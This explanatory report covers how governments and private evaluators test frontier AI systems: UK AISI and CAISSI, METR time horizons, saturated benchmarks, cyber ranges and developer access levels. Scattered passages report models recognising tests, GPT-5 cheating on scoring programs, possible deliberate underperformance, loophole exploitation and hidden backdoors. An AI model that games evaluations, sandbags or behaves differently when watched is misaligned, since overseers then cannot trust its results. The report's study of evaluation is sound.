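# International capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems

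## What frontier AI evaluation is and which governments do it

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, or products that run on them. An evaluation tests what such a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the models test them before release, and private research groups also test them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to do the same. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these bodies.

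A company that releases a model usually publishes a "system card", a report that includes results from its own tests, but the report can give few details of how the company got those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A government that wants to know whether a new model makes it easier to break into hospital computers can therefore trust the developer's results or find someone else to check.

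### One test from start to finish

In one kind of evaluation, testers build a target computer system and hide a "flag" in it, typically a short string of characters. They tell the model to find the flag, and give it tools, such as a command line and a way to run code, and a limit on the time, attempts or computing power it may use. Software passes the model's commands to the target and returns the output, so the model can try something, read the result and try again. At the end, a program checks whether the model found the flag. The testers repeat this over many targets, from easy to very hard, and the model's score is the share it solves.

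Testers call this a "capture the flag" challenge. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses the format extensively because testers can vary the skill tested and the difficulty, and nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

Automatic grading can miss serious mistakes. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. If the testers check only whether the booking exists, the agent passes even if it made a serious mistake along the way. To find such mistakes, they have to read the whole record of the agent's steps.

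The score also depends on the testers' own effort. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts all raise it, and the field's word for this work is elicitation. UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a determined user might get out of a model. So a success is stronger evidence than a failure: a model that finds the flag can find it, while a model that fails may only have had the wrong prompt. (Even a success can mislead if the model met the same task in training.)

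Many evaluations are simpler and resemble an exam. Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry test, in partnership with the US government's testing centre. It consists of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the answers right, and that the best scored around 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as open to misuse.

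That last result, whether the model declines a dangerous question, concerns its safeguards, while the accuracy figure measures its capability, or what it can do. Testers examine safeguards by trying to get around them, much as an attacker would. A highly capable model can still be reasonably safe to release if it keeps refusing despite these attempts, and a weak model can be badly protected. Safeguards can also make a capable model look weak, so UK AISI sometimes has to break them before it can measure capability.

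Tests of behaviour check what a model does unprompted, such as lying or taking actions outside its assignment. These results are the hardest to trust, since a model that recognises a test may behave better. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal, though he also thinks it is very difficult to generalise from test results to other settings.

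### Developers, private evaluators and states

The developer sees a model first and can test it at any point in training. It also has a product to sell, and it largely decides what to publish.

Private evaluators bring their own specialists and ideas, but only a few dozen such organisations exist, and most of what they want to test belongs to the companies. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access as an embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools.

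A state tester doesn't depend on developers for business. UK AISI adds that a public body can use secret information about who might misuse a model and how. The institute is arguing for its own existence, but the point seems right. A test of whether a model helps with weapons is only as good as the testers' knowledge of what a would-be attacker lacks, and governments don't share that knowledge freely with companies. State testers still cannot certify a model as safe. UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to do that.

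### What standing capacity consists of

A government has standing capacity to evaluate frontier AI if it can test each new system as it appears, without setting up a new project each time. This requires people, computing power, access to models, methods and a mandate. A government that entirely lacks any one of these has no standing capacity.

Evaluations need people because software does only the quick part of the work. In the scheme that UK AISI was piloting, automated tests take a few days and cover many areas, but with low accuracy. Reliable conclusions take another one to two weeks of manual work, and a deep assessment by domain experts can take several weeks. A body without such experts has no way to follow up on the concerns it flags.

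Every attempt in a test uses computing power, and good elicitation requires more attempts. A tester who cannot pay for them must either accept free access from the developer or run fewer attempts and get a less certain result. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester does not need permission to evaluate one but still needs the computers to run it.

Britain lost part of its access to frontier AI models in 2026, though the rest of its capacity to evaluate them remained in place. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The Trump administration nevertheless told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had judged them secure. The institute could still test public models, but it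 lost access for pre-deployment testing, which can influence a release. The administration reversed the policy in October. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was confident of the new arrangement but would not guarantee that it would last.

Evaluators need methods for interpreting scores. They cannot interpret a result of 40%, for example, without knowing how a human expert, a novice or last year's model did on the same tasks under the same conditions. A body that has not collected those baselines in advance has to start when the new model arrives.

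An evaluation body's mandate determines what it may test, who receives the results and what it may publish. The US centre is a cautionary example. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. In the same report, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays at all if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Later that month the centre still invited public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps a person do something harmful. However, the draft is guidance on method, and Congress had been asking since August about the missing reports on particular systems.

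### From Bletchley to a network of ten

Governments first took up the idea of these institutes at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The UK and the United States set up institutes that month. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to connect their institutes. There, 27 countries and the EU also recognised that governments should help to define capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger a safeguard or a review.

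The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission for the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten remain members in 2026.

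China and India are not members of the Network. China's absence matters because Chinese companies release strong models. Testers elsewhere can still download and evaluate the open-weight ones. The US centre, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But the Network has no Chinese government tester to compare results with.

Membership also does not prove that a country can test frontier AI systems. The founding members included "government-mandated offices" as well as institutes. All had an official assignment, but they varied in how much of the five-part capacity they had, and they still do.

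### UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. UK AISI tests whether AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, whether they can act autonomously, how they affect society, and how strong their safeguards are. It also wrote Inspect, an open-source program that other testers can use to run evaluations.

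The American body is on its third name. President Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name is official: it heads the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it was in press use by 12 October 2026. Older items on the same page still carry the name CAISI. (Canada's institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute,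 has those initials as well.)

President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of the old one, so "super intelligence" does not refer here to machines that surpass humans. The centre's tasks also changed little. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, assesses foreign systems and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Much of that list matches the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

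The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It therefore has legal powers to draw on when testing models, while UK AISI and CAISI rely on developers' cooperation. The Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it.

### Why the Network dropped "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* reported that the head of South Korea's institute gave much the same explanation.

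Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the Network among several bodies that had removed "safety" from their names. The sharper criticism had come earlier and concerned the national institutes. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, took the American name change as a sign of a deeper shift in the US government's goals for AI policy. A few weeks before the San Diego meeting, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) accused Britain of turning away from safety to align itself with the new American priorities.

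The order of events supports the critics, since the UK body changed its name in February, the US body in June and the Network in December. The Network's stated purpose also became narrower. At its launch, NIST listed four priorities for it: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and global inclusion. The 2025 announcement kept the parts about testing but left out safety research as a separate aim.

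The testing work continued, though, with the United States still taking part. NIST has published evaluation practices jointly with the Network under its new name, and members met again in Seoul in 2026, when they completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for a US administration hostile to the word to stay, though no member has said so publicly.

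## How far capability growth has outrun the tests

A test separates strong models from weak ones only while the strong ones still fail part of it. Once the best models pass nearly all of it, testers call it saturated and can learn little from it beyond the minimum those models can do. Several of the hardest tests became saturated in 2026, some within months of their launch, so a government planning a testing body needs to know how long a good test lasts and how much work the next one takes.

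### Measuring ability in human working time

Most scores have no unit that means anything outside the test. A rise from 40% to 60% on a chemistry exam shows that a model has become better at that exam. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a unit with a more direct meaning: the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR has continued the measurements since.

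METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. One way to write that curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Testers who want more reliability use the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which is always shorter.

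The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's results vary from one task to another. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

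The first four rows of the table below come from METR (2026), which had just enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The last row is METR's May 2026 result, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports it.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
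| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January figures are probably a little high for the recent models. METR found a modelling mistake in March, and its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* put the effect at up to 20%.

The last row includes "at least" because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns beside its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26.

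### How fast the horizon grows

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people usually summarise the trend as a doubling time. METR's estimate of that time depends heavily on the starting year. It is about 196 days for the trend measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the fastest about 17-fold.

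UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates from METR's data that the 80% time horizon doubles every 4.2 months for models since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. A four-month doubling time means an eightfold increase each year, and it seems a sensible middle figure for planning.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with its older task suite and 89 days with the new one. The change of suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, mostly because of the different tasks and random noise.

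METR also treats its human completion times as exact, although some rest on a few attempts and others on guesses. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the normal spread between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

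The pace appears to have increased. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already reported "at least 16 hours" in early May.

In November METR published a review of internal data at Anthropic, where it had worked from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI's help in Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this. The 1.9 figure also covers only one developer, and METR cautioned that progress before October 2025 may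 have been unusually slow.

### How long a test suite lasts

These numbers are enough for a rough estimate of a suite's useful life. The arithmetic that follows is not METR's own:

lifetime = doubling time × log2(longest reliable task ÷ current horizon)

In January 2026 the longest time horizon in METR's table was 320 minutes (5.3 hours), and the test suite gave reliable results up to 16 hours. A threefold increase, or about 1.6 doublings, would reach that limit. This would take 6.3 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 4.6 months if it doubled every 89 days.

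METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public tracker on 19 December 2025 and posted the 16-hour warning 140 days later, on 8 May 2026. The close match is partly luck, since these are publication dates and the models existed earlier. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's result by the full 20%, the faster estimate would also rise to 5.6 months. Still, anyone who did this calculation in January would have known that the suite was unlikely to last the year. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the newly enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

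The same formula gives the human testing time needed for the next suite. At four months per doubling, another year of headroom above 16 hours would require tasks of about 128 hours, each more than three weeks of full-time work. Twenty such tasks, with three human testers each, would take 20 × 3 × 128 = 7,680 person-hours, or about four people working for a year. If doubling took 89 days instead, the tasks would have to be about 275 hours long, and the total would more than double.

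Timing human testers is only part of the cost. Someone also has to design and build the tasks and check that the scoring works. Failed attempts add to the cost because METR averages only the successful ones, so a tester who gives up after three weeks has cost a lot of money and added nothing to the average. More money would let testers work at the same time, but each would still need those three weeks.

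METR extended its suite in November 2026 with tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also wrote in the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

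In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score them. The staff found none of them useful. Testing bodies trying to keep up with AI capabilities can probably use AI to write code for their tests, but on this evidence they can't yet rely on it to decide what the next test should be.

Evaluators can avoid the need for ever longer tasks by measuring how much each new model speeds people up on the same task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. It randomly assigned each of them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But each comparison needs a fresh group of skilled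 people, and a result about one script may be a poor guide to other work.

### The UK's cyber tests

UK AISI has had the same trouble with its cyber tests, and its trend estimates have held up even less well. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models substantially exceeded both trends. The institute did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

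The lifetime formula overestimates how long UK AISI's cyber suite would last. UK AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or 5.5 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the suite should have lasted more than two years. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its day, and a stronger starting point would shorten the estimate, but probably not to eight months. A body that had planned its next suite for 2027 would have had no working test suite for most of 2026.

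UK AISI could report horizons for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also means they understate what the models can do. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger exercises, and it thinks performance would improve further with more.

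Those larger exercises are "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network without defenders. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. UK AISI pointed out that a large jump in capability does not always require a new release. A pre-deployment test result can therefore go out of date while the developer is still working on the model.

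UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate route in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

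One model failed Zero Energy every time and the next two solved it every time, so the test never had a period in which some frontier models passed and their successors did better. Testers can reduce this problem by counting partial progress, as UK AISI does with the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Even so, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that five months of specialist work produced a test that the institute's strongest available models solved, in its words, "the first time we used it".

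### How long two public benchmarks lasted

Benchmarks from outside government have also become obsolete quickly. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best score then was about 5%, according to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* About 14 months after the launch, also in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98%. Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the benchmark plainly left little room to measure further progress.

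ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a score below 1% for the best model. Six months later OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in the set-up the foundation uses for fair comparisons, so by that measure the benchmark could still register some improvement. A testing body that adopted it as a long-term yardstick would have needed a replacement within about a year.

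### What longer tests would still miss

A government that paid for the 128-hour tasks would learn more about what models can do in a test, but two problems would remain.

Models may still recognise a test and behave differently, the problem on which Dan Selsam and Alex Mallen disagree. Longer tasks don't obviously help, since a model that spends longer in an artificial setting has more chances to notice something odd. Testers can look for signs that a model is holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the tests added to METR's confidence. Both steps depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable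 work.

The same review found many instances of GPT-5 cheating. Cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, raises a model's score, while holding back lowers it. METR now uses software to flag suspected cheating in its runs, and several people then check what was flagged. This takes time, and longer tasks produce longer records to check.

Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. UK AISI described the limits of Zero Energy in detail, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them. Nobody defended the network while the models attacked it. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into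 the outer machines. However, the models worked with a simple set-up and without human help, and the institute regards the result as a minimum.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up in capability. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported his warning that it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. A harder range would not settle those questions unless it included defenders. UK AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

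The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs on behalf of about 30 governments. It found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Even so, Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the report.

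### Whether time horizons overstate progress

Some critics think the bigger problem is that the tests make models look much better than they are. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart to suggest, often explicitly, that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The tasks behind the chart are tidier than most office work, since each has complete instructions and an answer that a program can check.

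Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case, using figures on AI performance inside the companies that build it. He calculates that models at Google reach 80% success on real research tasks only when the work takes a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, which already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates from METR's trend were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

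In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that hold the top places on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Other critics object to the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may only be able to rank models. If that is right, nobody can say how many times better one model is than another, and a doubling time has no clear meaning.

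METR accepts much of this. In its explanation of the chart, it says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, and it compares its tasks to work for a new hire who knows nothing about the project. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. Naam grants that the charts may be right about the benchmark. METR had also expected a gap, because specialists can be up to ten times faster than the people it timed.

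The defence of the trend is stronger than the defence of the level. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers looked beyond software, at tasks such as self-driving and computer use. The data were weaker there, but METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Fithian's flat stretch doesn't remove the trend either. It ends at about 30 minutes, and METR's best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 between April and December 2025, going by the dates on its tracker. That is a doubling about every 107 days, all of it on the part of the scale where Fithian found a nearly steady relationship. (This is a rough calculation from two models.)

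AI agents are also improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures are OpenAI's estimates about its own products, and success rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming. Even so, they are evidence that progress is not confined to benchmarks.

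The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Naam puts OpenAI's real-world horizon at 16 minutes for an 80% success rate, while the company's October figures suggest about two or three hours for 50%. METR's 16 hours for Mythos Preview is still several times longer than that, but far less than 33 times.

Which of these figures matters depends on why someone is testing. A company that wants to hand work to an agent needs it to succeed nearly every time, so METR's 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of the tasks it could hand over. An attacker can try again after a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against Zero Energy cost $168, so even a model that failed nine times out of ten would be cheap to use against a valuable target, provided that nobody noticed the failures. Success rates too low for an employer therefore still matter to a government testing whether a model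 could help with an attack.

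## Getting access to the models

Help Net Security reports that UK AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards disabled. OpenAI doesn't sell models without safeguards, so it almost certainly helped to provide them. It could have refused, since no British law requires developers to share their models. Even a testing body with excellent staff and well-made tests needs the developer's permission for most of the models it cares about.

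### What a tester needs from the developer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Even this can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. A developer can provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it never trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also let the tester switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A tester with only the public product must get past these safeguards before measuring capability, and usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result.

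Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. It also lets the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own data. The probabilities matter because sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who samples 100 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^100), and would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance. A tester who can read the probabilities can feed in the dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. (This works only for answers that the tester thought of in advance.)

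With white-box access, the tester can read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The tester can also get the model's gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

Information from the developer helps the tester interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: the training data, the set-up in which the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. For example, a model may decline a question because of the developer's standing instructions, and a tester who can read them won't mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. Developers can disclose a little or a lot of each kind. OpenAI once told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR had to take this on trust, whereas full internal reports and transcripts would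 have let it check.

Evaluators get far less time with models than the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate. The Code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets that time at 20 business days or more for most evaluations. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which UK AISI's own schedule treats as enough time for little more than automated tests.

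Deeper access can make up for only some of the lost time. A tester who can read probabilities needs fewer samples, but testers also need time to use what they receive. Information can't replace deeper access either. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has the full training data.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels, and each level includes everything in the one below it.

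| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can find | What the tester can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control over classifiers; basic information; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, some ways around the safeguards, a rough idea of capability | Backdoors, rare behaviour, abilities that need stronger elicitation |
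| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses; details of deployment settings and of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Abilities that prompting alone doesn't bring out, specific gaps in the safeguards, more precise scores | Behaviour that shows only in the model's internals, including some deliberate underperformance |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the classifiers themselves; full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden abilities, signs of deliberate underperformance, mistakes in the developer's own results | Changes to the model after the test, differences between the test and real use |

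The gaps listed for AL3 are an inference from problems that earlier tests have run into, as the taxonomy itself names none.

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code of Practice calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to methods beyond that. This is their reading of the Code, which doesn't define appropriate access in detail. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability. Judging by the evidence from 2026, most new flagship models belong in the second group.

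Actual tests do not fit neatly into these levels. UK AISI's test of Sonnet 4.5 was shorter than AL1 requires. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and the US centre several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and documented weaknesses, and some of this counts as AL2 access. A reader told only that a body "has access" to a model therefore learns very little about how good its test can be.

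AL3 was still theoretical in January 2026. Researchers had shown on open models that white-box methods uncover behaviour that other methods miss, but no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model.

### Voluntary agreements

Most government testing of closed models relies on agreements that either side can leave. UK AISI has long-standing arrangements with the major developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The paper also points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

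According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. Developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit, and the committee wanted the next government to identify any that had refused.

The American centre, then still called CAISI, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and it used some models with reduced safeguards. But that count doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how deep the centre's access was, and the centre has since stopped publishing its research.

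A tester that relies on developers' goodwill also has to be careful about what it publishes. Kelly notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that, before September 2026, UK AISI had published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic then launched the next version without giving it to the institute. Nothing suggests that the post was the cause, and the reported reasons had to do with Washington. But an institute with no right of access has to consider that a developer might withhold a model in response to what the institute publishes.

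### Legal powers in the European Union

The European Commission can demand access to models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it require documents and information from the developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

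The Commission can request access to the model for such an evaluation, through a programming interface or other technical means, and this can include the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

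In principle, this power covers everything in AL3 except the time, and a developer can't later withdraw the access. It is much less useful for pre-deployment testing, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The power therefore applies mostly after release. The Code of Practice partly fills that gap, since signatories commit to outside evaluations with appropriate access, but signing is voluntary.

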